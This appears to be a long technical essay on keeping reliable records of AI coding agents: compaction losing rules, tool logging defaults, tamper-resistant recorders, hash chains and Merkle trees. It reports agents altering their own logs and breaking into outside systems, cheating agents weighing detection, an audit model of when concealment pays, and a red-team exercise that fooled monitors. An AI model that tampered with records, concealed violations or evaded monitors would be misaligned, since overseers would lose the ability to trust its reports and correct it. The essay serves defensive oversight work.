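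In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington measured how often compaction happens in ordinary work, using session logs from their own daily use of Claude Code and Codex. Their public data has since grown to 665,453 agent steps, each a model call and any tool calls that followed. They removed the text for privacy and detect compactions from changes in input size. They count a drop as a compaction if it removes at least 64,000 tokens, starts from at least 75 percent of the session's peak, and isn't followed by a return to 75 percent of the earlier level within three steps.

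TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* reports that, by this measure, 8.8 percent of 8,058 sessions had at least one compaction. The share was 17.4 percent for Codex and 4.4 percent for Claude Code. Zhu and colleagues link the difference to Codex's shorter context. Sessions with any compaction had 3.5 on average. About 79 percent of compactions followed a tool result rather than a user message, so they happened in the middle of the agent's work, when the user may not have been watching.

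These figures probably understate how common compaction is in long runs. Half of the sessions in the first release of the data contained only one user request, and short sessions rarely fill a context window. The method also misses any compaction that removes fewer than 64,000 tokens, and some harnesses compact well before the context reaches that size. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites reports of compaction at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens.

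### What the summaries lose

Chen, at the Beijing Institute of Technology, tested whether rules survive compaction. In each test session, the agent first received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It then worked through a long series of harmless tasks and finally received a request to do something the rule prohibited. Software determined whether the agent had broken the rule by checking its tool call, for example by looking at the recipient's address, so no human or AI judge was needed.

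Seven models each ran nine such tasks three times, for a total of 189 sessions per condition. When the rule was fully visible, no model broke it. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30 percent of sessions. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action in 47 percent of sessions, so compaction removed roughly two-thirds of the rule's effect. The violation rate after compaction ranged from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

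The two worst models broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never received it. Chen suggests that the summary drops the rule while making the pending task look normal. But DeepSeek broke the rule in about 16 of 27 sessions after compaction and about 10 of 27 when it had never received the rule, and that difference could easily be chance.

The main result doesn't depend on that comparison. An AI judge checked whether each compacted context still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where it survived and in 38 percent of the 315 where it was missing. Some of these sessions included planted text that encouraged the summariser to drop the rule, so 315 out of 405 isn't a natural rate of loss. In a separate check of 81 compaction sessions, at least two of three judges found the rule missing from 63. One judge marked it as missing every time,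 which probably inflated the count.

Chen deliberately used tight word limits in the main experiment. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule dropped from 88 to 23 percent. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which rose from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds in one test.

The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 percent of sessions when it worked from its own summary, but in 53 percent when it worked from one by DeepSeek. In another test, Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, and GLM-5.1 broke it 60 percent of the time. When Chen put the rule back, the rate fell to zero. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so a context of that length wasn't enough to cause the failures.

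Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for ordinary company rules, such as spending limits, but by only 6 points for safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. The smaller increase may come from the model's training rather than from summaries preserving safety norms better. A model may refuse to reveal the number even when its context no longer contains the rule, but it would not have learned from training that a particular company caps purchases at $100.

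A complete transcript can mislead an investigator about such a failure. Suppose an agent follows a rule and refuses to email a contract to an outside lawyer. A compaction then replaces the older messages with a summary that omits the rule, and the agent later sends the contract. The full transcript shows the rule, the refusal and then the email, so an investigator may conclude that the agent knowingly broke the rule. To see what happened, the investigator needs the text of the summary and the point at which it replaced the older messages.

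Chen's remedy is for the harness to keep a separate copy of the rules and put them back into the context word for word after every compaction. In the main experiment, this reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. A summary might also drop a failed attempt, since, like a rule, it doesn't look essential to the next step, but Chen didn't test that. The operator can check by asking the agent after step 4 which attempts have failed so far.

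### How other tools differ

Codex also writes a JSON Lines file for each session. *Codex CLI Session History* (Vaughan, 2026) describes these files as append-only and indexed by a separate database. Compaction summaries get their own type of entry, but in its default mode Codex leaves some internal events out of the file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle*). *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the `--ephemeral` option as a way to prevent Codex from writing a session file at all.

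Codex also has a `history.jsonl` file, which is easy to confuse with the session files. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes an optional size limit for it. If the limit is set, Codex drops the oldest entries once the file exceeds it, so the file isn't append-only.

Codex also limits how much of each tool's output it stores in its history. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration, gives an example value of 12,000 tokens. The 18,402 lines that experiment 6 printed in the sample record would exceed that. The operator should therefore make the failed command in step 1 print a very long result, with one phrase at the beginning, one in the middle and one at the end.

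Companies often send agent records to a central system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting logs and measurements from software. Codex supports this, but exports the raw text of user prompts only if someone turns that option on. An archive built from the default export could therefore record that a user sent a prompt without including its text.

Tools differ most in how they handle old versions of files. By default, the coding agent Cline saves a snapshot of the project every time it changes a file or runs a command, using a feature called *Checkpoints*. In the classifier example, Cline would keep many plan versions that Claude Code's checkpoints would miss. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, can keep snapshots in a hidden repository, but only if the user enables the feature.

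LangGraph and AutoGen are toolkits for building agents, so what an agent keeps depends on the components its developer chooses. Chen repeated the rule test with several of these components, running DeepSeek 20 times on each. The agent broke the rule in 65 percent of runs with a LangGraph component that summarises old messages, and in 100 percent with an AutoGen component that drops the oldest messages without summarising them. Both results concern the working context. If the developer hasn't stored the original messages elsewhere, neither the agent nor an investigator can recover them.

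The open-source agent OpenClaw adds each compaction summary to its transcript and keeps recent messages intact, according to documentation from when it was called Clawdbot. Newer documentation refers to a switch to SQLite, a database program. A database can overwrite an entry as easily as add one, so this kind of change is a good reason to rerun the whole test.

The table compares the defaults.

| Content | Claude Code | Codex | Other tools |
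|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and tool calls | Appended to the transcript, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days | Appended to the session file, without some internal events | LangGraph and AutoGen: up to the developer |
| Older working context | Summarised near the limit | Summarised near the limit, with an entry in the session file | OpenClaw: summarised, with an entry in the transcript. AutoGen's buffered context: omitted |
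| Reasoning text | Encrypted | Summarised, with the full text encrypted | Depends on the model's provider |
| Sub-agent's steps | Appended to a separate file; the main agent gets only the final message | Check with step 3 | Check with step 3 |
| Plan and memory files | Overwritten | Overwritten | Overwritten |
| Earlier versions of project files | Snapshot before each user prompt, for the latest 100; most shell edits omitted | Undo feature off | Cline: snapshot after each change or command. Kiro: omitted |
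| User prompts in an OpenTelemetry export | Check the export settings | Omitted | Check the export settings |

### Commits and clean-up scripts

Version control with Git can fill some of these gaps. Git stores a snapshot of a project's files at each commit, but not their states between commits. If the agent commits only after experiment 20, Git keeps only the last version of the plan. Git also skips files on the project's ignore list, which often includes logs and large result files.

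Anyone who can write to the repository can usually rewrite its history too. One command replaces the latest commit with a new version, another combines several commits into one, and a forced push then replaces the branch on the server. Programmers routinely do this to tidy their work before a colleague reviews it, and an agent with access to Git can do it for the same reason. The replaced commits usually survive for some weeks on the machine where the rewriting happened, so an investigator should copy that machine's repository early.

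Each Git commit's identifier is a hash that depends on the files and the commits before it, so rewriting an old commit changes its identifier and those of all later commits. An operator who records the latest identifier elsewhere can therefore detect a rewrite. The harness can also commit the file versions it saves after every tool call to a repository separate from the one the agent tidies, and push those commits to a server that rejects force pushes.

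Another program can delete records that an agent tool is set to keep. gptme's *Trajectory Persistence*, a page of working rules from an open-source agent project, reports that a clean-up script deleted 3,011 run records over five days in April 2026. The user had set `cleanupPeriodDays` to 1,000,000, or more than 2,700 years, but the script ignored that setting, which controls Claude Code's own clean-up.

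The project lists four safeguards, all of which failed. The script broke the general rule against deleting run records and bypassed the retention setting. Nobody had yet made second copies of the files, and the snapshots of the whole machine were older than the lost records. The project has since added backups and health checks. A daily count of stored runs might have exposed the deletion while most of the files still existed.

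The new backups use hard links, which are additional names for the same data on disk and take up almost no extra space. Deleting a file under its original name leaves the data available under the other name. But if a program changes the file's contents in place, both names lead to the changed version. Hard links therefore protect against an accidental deletion like the one in April, but not against in-place edits or disk failure. A separate copy on another machine protects against all three, provided the copying process doesn't replace intact older versions with damaged new ones.

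### Whether people can read what remains

A record that survives may still be unreadable. Claude Code's transcripts and memory files are plain text, but their format changes between versions, so a script that reads them today may fail after an update. Anthropic recommends using the tool's export command or documented interfaces instead of reading the files directly. Zhu and colleagues found that the logs of both Claude Code and Codex contain the full reasoning only in encrypted form. The operator should also check that the compaction summaries are readable.

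An agent's notes are useful to investigators partly because current tools store them as sentences. A developer could instead store memory as long lists of numbers that only the model can interpret. An append-only log of that memory would show when it changed, but not what the agent had remembered.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines five sources of information for oversight, including memory design. The paper was written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them, and recommends that developers track and report changes that affect oversight.

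As part of the test, an operator can watch for such changes by asking a colleague who didn't see the run to search the stored files for the failed attempt, the replaced plan and the rule from before the compaction. If the data is there but the colleague can't find one of these, the operator needs a readable export before putting the tool into use.

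## Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

Even a complete and readable record is weak evidence about an agent that could have edited it. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent in the classifier example swapped the test images. If an agent that swapped them would leave a clean record only 5 percent of the time, finding a clean record lowers that probability to about 0.6 percent. If the agent can edit the record and would leave a clean one 80 percent of the time after a swap, the probability falls only to about 8 percent. An entry that shows a swap is more reliable evidence and deserves attention even in a file the agent controlled, because an agent has little reason to invent a swap.

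*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) recounts that agents in a July 2026 security evaluation at OpenAI altered parts of their own records. The paper's own experiment tested whether AI models cheat on small coding tasks. It ran the agents in a container, a walled-off environment on a computer, and recorded all their actions outside it, where they couldn't tamper with the log. *Truthgate* (2026), another study of cheating by coding agents, advises against scoring an agent on tests that run in its workspace, a transcript stored there, or logs that it writes.

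### Five places to record

An operator can record an agent's work at five points. One is a *gateway*, a server that receives tool calls and forwards the permitted ones to the tools.

| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | The plans and reasons that the agent wrote down | Anything the agent left out or deleted | The agent |
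| Harness | Model inputs and outputs, tool calls and returned results | What a script did beyond the text it printed | Anyone with access to the harness's account, sometimes including the agent |
| Gateway | Each request that passes through, with its arguments, identity and response | Local commands, and traffic that takes another route | The gateway's administrators |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, network connections opened | The purpose of an action, and usually the content of encrypted traffic | The machine's administrators, including an agent with administrator rights |
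| Outside service's log | Requests that reached the service, and what it did with them | The agent's reasoning, and attempts that never arrived | The service's staff, and any account with rights over the log |

Suppose the agent runs a script that emails its results to a colleague and then deletes the results file. The agent's notes might contain only "Report sent". The harness records the command and any output the script printed. The operating system can log the deletion and a connection to the mail server, but not the message. The mail server has the message, the recipient and the time, but no record of the deleted file.

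On a laptop, the harness commonly runs a coding agent's commands under the user's own account, which also owns the transcript folder. The agent can therefore change or delete the transcript as easily as its own notes. Running the agent's commands in a container that can't reach the folder prevents this.

A gateway works as a recorder only if the agent can't reach other systems without going through it. The operator should therefore keep the passwords for email, databases and other services at the gateway, rather than give them to the agent, and block all of the agent's network connections except the one to the gateway.

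An agent can't easily avoid operating-system logs, but they are hard to read. Zhang points out in *Right to History* (2026) that they record individual system calls, which are programs' requests for files or network access, and can't link these to the agent's actions. Zhang's alternative, PunkGo, is a small trusted program that runs on the user's machine, between the agent and the things it acts on. The agent submits each action with its type, target and content. PunkGo refuses the action if the agent has no right to change that target. Otherwise it gives the action the next sequence number and adds an entry to its log.

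PunkGo treats the model, the tools, the user interface and the network as untrusted, but it protects the log only against agents without administrator rights. Zhang acknowledges that someone with those rights could stop PunkGo, edit the stored data and rebuild the log to match.

### Why two records are better than one

Two records are worth comparing when different software writes them and different people control them. To hide an email, an agent would have to change both the transcript and the mail server's log, and access to one doesn't give it access to the other. A comparison can also reveal accidental omissions. A second copy of the transcript protects against later deletion, but if the harness never recorded an event, both copies lack it.

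The need is greater when several agents share a task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, notes that the agents plan across many separate contexts, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning.

To match entries, the harness can give each tool call a random identifier and send it with the request, so that the gateway or service logs the same identifier. An investigator can then list the identifiers that appear on only one side. If the computing cluster ran 23 training jobs and the transcript lists 20, three jobs need explaining. The mismatch may be innocent, since a service can run a job twice after a lost reply and two machines' clocks can disagree.

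### Rules for the recorder

The harness should run an action only after the recorder confirms that it has safely stored an entry for it. Many logging programs hold entries in memory and write them in batches, so a crash can destroy the last few seconds of the log, which often matter most. Storing the entry first means that a start entry, like entry 41 in the sample record, remains after a crash. If it has no matching result entry, the action may or may not have taken effect, and the investigator has to check the affected service.

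The agent's account should have no right to edit or delete entries. The recorder needs its own account, which can add entries but not remove them. Anyone who took over that account could add false entries but couldn't erase the earlier true ones. Linux can mark a file as append-only, but an administrator can remove the mark, so this offers little protection on a machine where the agent has administrator rights.

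Administrators make mistakes too, and attackers steal their passwords. Some cloud storage services therefore let a customer lock a file for a set period, during which the service refuses every request to change or delete it. In the strictest versions, even the customer's administrators can't shorten the period. Such a lock would stop a clean-up script like the one that deleted gptme's run records. It would also stop an operator from promptly removing personal data logged by accident, so the length of the lock has to be chosen carefully.

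Many recorders sign their entries. A digital signature is a code computed from an entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the agent can read the secret key, it can sign a false entry that passes the check. The key should therefore stay in a separate process or a hardware device that produces signatures without releasing the key.

Protecting the signing key isn't enough if the recorder signs whatever the agent submits. When an agent runs a program under PunkGo, the log entry repeats a hash that the submitter supplied for the program's output files. A recorder that hashed the files itself would give better evidence.

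Finally, the operator needs to know when recording stops, because a broken recorder and an idle agent both leave no new entries. A crashed recorder can't report its own failure, so the alarm has to come from another machine. The recorder can send that machine a short signal every minute, and the machine can raise an alarm if a signal is late or a sequence number is missing. The operator can also compare the number of logged model calls with the number on the model provider's bill.

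### The reference monitor test

These rules closely follow an old standard in computer security. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device. It must meet three requirements: programs always invoke it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify.

A recorder that only logs actions isn't a reference monitor, because it can't block them. It comes much closer if no action can run until the recorder has stored an entry for it. The requirement that a reference monitor be "always invoked" then means that no tool, password or network route lets the agent act without the recorder. Separate accounts, locked storage and protected keys help meet the requirement that nobody can tamper with the recorder.

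An ordinary harness does worst on size. It manages prompts, tools, compaction and the user's screen, and its developers change it often, so a reviewer can hardly check it all. A small recorder that only receives, numbers and stores entries is much easier to verify. The recorder shouldn't depend on a language model to decide what to log or how to summarise it, because nobody can verify a model in the same way. PunkGo follows this design, but Zhang leaves machine-checked verification of its code to future work.

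### What audits do when an agent can conceal

An agent may behave differently if it expects someone to check the record. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, model this as economists model crime and punishment. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal. The provider, the company that sets the agent's training objective, commits in advance to a lottery that determines how a run will be checked. It also chooses how heavily the objective penalises a detected violation.

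In a simplified version, let *G* be the agent's gain from a violation, *c* the cost of concealing it, *p* the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit detects the violation despite the concealment, and *S* the penalty. The violation pays if

G − c − p × d × S > 0.

Suppose the penalty is 20 units and an audit detects an open violation 90 percent of the time. Concealing the violation reduces the agent's payoff by 4 units and lowers the chance of detection to 20 percent. One agent would gain 5 units from a violation and another would gain 10. Each picks the option with the highest payoff.

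| | Audits in 25% of runs | Audits in 50% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would gain 5 | Violates openly, caught 22.5% of the time | Follows the rules |
| Agent that would gain 10 | Violates openly, caught 22.5% of the time | Violates and conceals, caught 10% of the time |

Doubling the audits deters the first agent but makes concealment worthwhile for the second. If each agent does 100 runs, violations fall from 200 to 100, while expected detections fall from 45 to 10. An overseer who counted only detections would think the problem had shrunk much more than it had.

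To deter every violation, the audit probability must be at least the largest value of (*G* − *c*) / (*d* × *S*). For the second agent, the value for concealment is 6 / (0.2 × 20) = 1.5, so even auditing every run wouldn't deter it. If the provider raises the penalty to 300, the value falls to 0.1, and auditing just over 10 percent of runs is enough. But if concealment can erase all the evidence, *d* is zero, and the agent keeps its 6 units no matter how large the penalty is or how frequent the audits are. The operator then has to make the evidence harder to erase, raise *c* for concealment above *G*, or reduce the gain from the violation.

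Rare audits therefore deter every type of agent only if evidence survives concealment, agents can't find out beforehand which runs will be audited, and the provider can make the penalty large enough. Suppose the second agent could give up 1 unit of payoff to learn whether a run will be audited. It could then violate only in unaudited runs, for an expected payoff of 10 × (1 − *p*) − 1. This stays positive until the provider audits 90 percent of runs, and a larger penalty doesn't help because the agent never risks it.

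The condition on penalties fails when the worst outcome is losing credit for the task. If an agent can't solve a task legitimately and gets no credit for stopping, trying to cheat is never worse than giving up, as long as the attempt takes no effort or resources. Credit for stopping would change that. Gans and Holden think this was part of what went wrong in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected disqualification at worst, and the grader was fixed in advance, which made learning about it worthwhile. Gans and Holden also think evidence of the main violation survived the known attempts to alter it. So a protected record doesn't deter much by itself if the penalties and the timing of audits are wrong.

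Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, rightly stresses that this theoretical result is a prediction rather than a measured failure rate. The model assumes that the agent understands the odds and weighs losses against gains. It also assumes that the agent loses something by concealing things and that a penalty in the training objective changes what the trained agent prefers. Gans and Holden acknowledge that the last two assumptions may not hold for an AI agent, which may conceal things using the provider's computing resources and lose nothing itself.

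The laboratory evidence is mixed. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a third of the cheating agents considered in their reasoning whether they would be caught, so some agents do take detection into account. But *Truthgate* found that adding one sentence to the agent's instructions removed most cheating, whether the sentence announced a reviewer, announced a recording or just stated the norm. The remaining cheating didn't move into a channel that the instructions described as unwatched, although the model might lead one to expect that it would. This finding comes from one AI model, Anthropic's Sonnet, and one wording of each sentence, so it gives reason for doubt but isn't a refutation.

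### Recorders as critical infrastructure

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Rein (2026) argues that developers should treat recording systems as "security-critical infrastructure". Current models still seem fairly bad at concealing misbehavior, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning text and logs. In one case at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing its work three minutes later. But this kind of monitoring works only while agents can't subvert it.

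Rein would treat everything an agent produces as untrusted input, which software must handle as if an attacker had written it. This applies to the programs that display a record as well as those that store it. If text in a transcript could change how a display program or an AI monitor behaves, the record could mislead its reader even if no one had altered the file. Developers would therefore need to restrict who can change these programs, review each change and pay people to attack them.

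In one such attack, described in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current models would find such an attack very hard. That conclusion would weaken if models could plan the attack without writing text that monitors can read.

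### What a protected record costs

The delay can be small. Zhang measured a median of under 1.3 milliseconds per action for PunkGo, and a capacity of about 400 actions per second. At that median, a run of a thousand tool calls would take about 1.3 seconds longer, which is little when each model call takes seconds. A recorder on another machine adds a network trip to every action, so if each trip took 50 milliseconds, the same run would take 50 seconds longer. Waiting for confirmation of every system call could slow a run far more, because a busy program can make many thousands per second. An operator could require confirmation for each tool call and send the operating-system log in batches.

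The engineering work probably costs more. Someone has to move passwords to the gateway, close other network routes, set up the accounts and repeat the checks whenever the team adds a tool. Agents that install software often need administrator rights, which could let them tamper with a recorder on the same machine. The operator can give the agent those rights inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and run the recorder outside it.

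The operator also has to decide whether agents should stop when the recorder fails. If they stop, every outage interrupts work, and even a recorder that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. Stopping halfway through a task can also do damage, for example if an agent has taken a database offline to repair it. If agents carry on, nobody can reconstruct what they did during the outage, and anyone who can crash the recorder can act without leaving a record.

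A backup recorder makes outages less frequent, but operators still have to decide what agents may do during one. A sensible compromise is to let agents keep reading files and running calculations in an isolated workspace, but hold back emails, payments, deletions and changes to live systems until the recorder confirms entries again. Where an interruption could be dangerous, a person should be able to approve specific actions and log them separately.

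## Making later changes detectable with hash chains and Merkle trees

Locked storage and separate accounts make a log hard to change, but an administrator can still abuse their access, and a copy may end up on a less protected machine. A single hash of the finished log can reveal later changes, but the recorder can compute it only when the run ends, and a mismatch doesn't show which entry changed. A *hash chain* deals with both problems by giving each entry a hash that depends on all the entries before it.

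### Four entries in a chain

Let H be a hash function such as SHA-256, and let ‖ mean joining two pieces of data end to end. The recorder computes the hash of entry *i* as

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

and stores it with the entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the recorder uses a fixed starting value, h₀. Here is a chain of four entries from the classifier run, with invented and shortened hashes.

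| Entry | Record | What the recorder hashes | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: beat 81% | h₀ and record 1 | 3fa2... |
| 2 | Experiment 6 timed out, no score | 3fa2... and record 2 | 9c41... |
| 3 | Experiment 14 scored 84% | 9c41... and record 3 | e07b... |
| 4 | Report: use the setting from experiment 14 | e07b... and record 4 | 51d8... |

To check an entry, a verifier hashes its record together with the previous entry's stored hash and compares the result with the entry's own stored hash. Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "Experiment 6 scored 80%", so that the agent seems to have tested every setting. The verifier now computes b618..., which doesn't match the stored 9c41..., so the check fails at entry 2. The editor can also replace the stored hash, but the check then fails at entry 3, because the recorder computed that entry's hash, e07b..., from 9c41....

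| What the editor replaces | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Last hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | 51d8... |
| Record 2 and its hash | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | 51d8... |
| Record 2 and the hashes of entries 2 and 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | 51d8... |
| Record 2 and the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Different |

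Deleting entry 2, or swapping it with entry 3, breaks the chain in the same way. But after the full set of replacements, the file is consistent again, and only someone who recorded 51d8... beforehand can tell that it has changed. With the chain, it is therefore enough to guard that one 32-byte value instead of the whole log.

### What still passes the check

If someone deletes the last two entries of a four-entry hash chain, the first two still pass verification, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) overlooks this when it says that auditors can replay a hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. The paper's verifier reports how many events it checked, so an auditor can detect that entries are missing from the end, but only if they get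 the correct number from another source.

A closing entry makes it somewhat easier to detect that records were cut from the end of a log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which each session should end with an entry that can include the number of records. A crash can leave a session without this entry, so Sharif recommends that a monitoring system then write a substitute. If someone cuts off the last twenty entries, the monitoring system might therefore close the log properly and attribute the missing entry to a crash.

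Rebuilding the whole chain is easy for anyone who can write to the file. Sharif estimates that putting a record into standard form takes about 0.1 milliseconds and hashing it takes 0.01 milliseconds, so rebuilding 10,000 entries would take about a second. If each entry is signed, a forger who has the key would need another 10 to 20 seconds.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an entry that was false when it was written, such as a recorded score of 84 percent for a classifier that scored 79 percent.

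### Keys that the recorder erases

Linked hashes began as a defence against backdating. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a service that certifies when clients submitted their documents, and uses linked hashes to stop the service from helping a client fake a date. The client submits a hash of the document, and the service issues a certificate that includes a hash linking it to the previous client's request. To backdate a document, the service would have to fit it between two requests for which other clients already hold certificates. A company that keeps its agents' hash chain to itself lacks this protection, because nobody outside the company holds such certificates.

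Bellare and Yee studied a different threat in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997), in which an intruder takes over a machine that has kept an accurate log until then. They wanted to protect the entries written before the takeover, and called this protection *forward integrity*. Their method uses a message authentication code, here called a seal, which is a short code computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check a seal, but can also make one.

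The recorder therefore changes its key constantly. In waxseal, a Python library that applies this idea to agent logs, the recorder seals the hash of each entry with the current key, hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key. If Aᵢ is the key for entry *i*, then

Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ).

A trusted person keeps a copy of the first key on another machine and can compute all the later ones from it.

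Suppose an agent breaks out of its container and takes over the recorder just after entry 3. The only key on the machine is now A₄. The agent can compute A₅ and every later key, but it can't feasibly run the hash function backwards to get A₂. It can therefore rewrite entry 2 and rebuild the chain, but it can't make a valid seal for the new entry. It can still write any content as entry 4.

Schneier and Kelsey combined changing keys with a hash chain in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). They also encrypted each entry with a key derived from the current secret, so an intruder couldn't read earlier entries.

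The current key can also show that entries were deleted from the end of the log. If the agent deletes entries 2 and 3, one entry remains, so the machine should hold key A₂. It holds A₄ instead, and the agent can't recover A₂ to replace it. The agent could destroy the key file, but a missing key is suspicious too. waxseal's developer added checks of this kind after people reported in 2023 that the sealing feature of journald, a common Linux logging program, had flaws.

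Sealing fails if an old key survives, for example in a backup or a virtual machine snapshot. Waxseal's developer concedes that Python can't reliably wipe keys from memory. Whoever holds the first key can also forge the entire log, so sealing can protect an operator from an agent that escapes, but it doesn't protect a customer or regulator from the operator.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses the harder case where nobody ever trusts the machine that keeps the log. The machine has to prove repeatedly to outsiders that it hasn't changed anything. With a hash chain those proofs become very large, so the paper uses a tree instead.

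### A Merkle tree over eight records

A *Merkle tree* is a tree of hashes whose top value, the root, depends on every record below it. Suppose a log contains the results of experiments 1 to 8. The recorder hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only the root is left.

```
                        root
                 /               \
            t1-4                   t5-8
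          /      \               /      \
      t1-2        t3-4       t5-6        t7-8
      /  \        /  \       /  \        /  \
    t1    t2    t3    t4   t5    t6    t7    t8
```

Here t6 is the hash of record 6, t5-6 is the hash of t5 and t6 joined together, and so on. Crosby and Wallach put a 0 in front of a record before hashing it and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record.

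An *inclusion proof* shows that a record is in the tree. Suppose an investigator has the root and wants to confirm that the log contains the timeout of experiment 6. The recorder sends record 6 and three hashes: t5, t7-8 and t1-4. The investigator then works up the tree:

1. Hash record 6 to get t6.
2. Hash t5 with t6 to get t5-6.
3. Hash t5-6 with t7-8 to get t5-8.
4. Hash t1-4 with t5-8, and compare the result with the root.

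If they match, record 6 is in the log, in sixth place, with exactly this text. The investigator can confirm this without seeing any other record.

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer tree extends an older one without changing it. Suppose the investigator noted the root after four experiments, t1-4. After eight experiments, the recorder supplies the new root and one hash, t5-8. The investigator hashes t1-4 with t5-8 and checks that the result matches the new root. If someone had changed experiment 2 in the meantime, the recorder would have to find some other value that combines with the old root to give the new one, which is infeasible.

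The proof is this short because four is a power of two, so the whole old tree becomes a branch of the new one. In Crosby and Wallach's example of a log growing from three events to seven, the proof takes five hashes. Proofs stay small in large logs because doubling the number of records adds only one level to the tree.

| Proving that one entry is in the log | Hash chain, on average | Merkle tree |
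|---|---|---|
| A million entries, 32-byte hashes | 500,000 hashes, or 16 MB | 20 hashes, or 640 bytes |
| 80 million entries, as Crosby and Wallach report | 800 MB | About 3 KB |

The chain needs so much data because a verifier has to recompute every step from the entry being checked to the latest hash. The figures assume that the recorder can send a hash in place of each later record. If the chain hashes the records directly, as in the formula above, the recorder has to send their full text.

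Crosby and Wallach tested their tree on system logs from 13 university servers, replaying four million events twenty times to get 80 million. On one processor core, it could add 1,750 events per second. Signing took 83 percent of that work, and moving it to other hardware raised the rate to 10,500. The tree took up 13.6 GB on top of the 14.0 GB log. The test machine produced 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent events but only 32 for events anywhere in the log, because it had to fetch old hashes from disk. Even these 2009 rates would be ample for an agent that makes a few tool calls per second. A new log should use a different hash function, though, because they used SHA-1, for which researchers have since found different files with the same hash.

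An investigator can also use their tree to check that a search result is complete, which helps in finding abandoned attempts. Suppose the recorder labels every failed experiment, and every hash in the tree also covers a flag for whether anything beneath it failed. An investigator asks for all failures among the eight experiments. The recorder returns record 6, along with the hashes t5, t7-8 and t1-4, each flagged as containing no failures. The investigator recomputes the root from the hashes and flags, and it won't match if the recorder changed a flag to hide a second failure. This check relies on the recorder having labelled the failures correctly when they happened.

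### When a chain is enough

Crosby and Wallach consider hash chains practical only for small logs or where every auditor already receives every event. Both conditions often hold for agents' logs. An investigator studying a run usually gets the entire log, and hashing a thousand entries takes a fraction of a second. In Sharif's example, a busy agent produces 10,000 records a day. At 0.11 milliseconds per record, checking a year of them would take under seven minutes.

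A Merkle tree is worth building when someone needs to check one entry without seeing the rest, such as a customer who wants proof of what an agent did on their account, or when outsiders regularly check that a large log has only grown. It is rarely worth building for speed alone. An operator can combine hash chains with a Merkle tree by keeping a chain for each run and building the tree over the last hash of every run. A customer can then check one run against the shared root, and nobody can delete a whole run from the tree without changing that root.

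### What three designs for AI leave unprotected

The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues at Brown University, published in January 2026, is a small Python library. It mainly records events in a model's history, such as fine-tuning runs, evaluations, approvals and requests served, but developers can add other events. Each event's hash covers its content and the previous event's hash, with the fixed word "GENESIS" standing in for the previous hash in the first event. The hashes don't use a key, so anyone who can write to the file can change an event and rebuild the chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding signatures and outside timestamps for stronger deployments, and leave large-scale coordination between several writers to future work.

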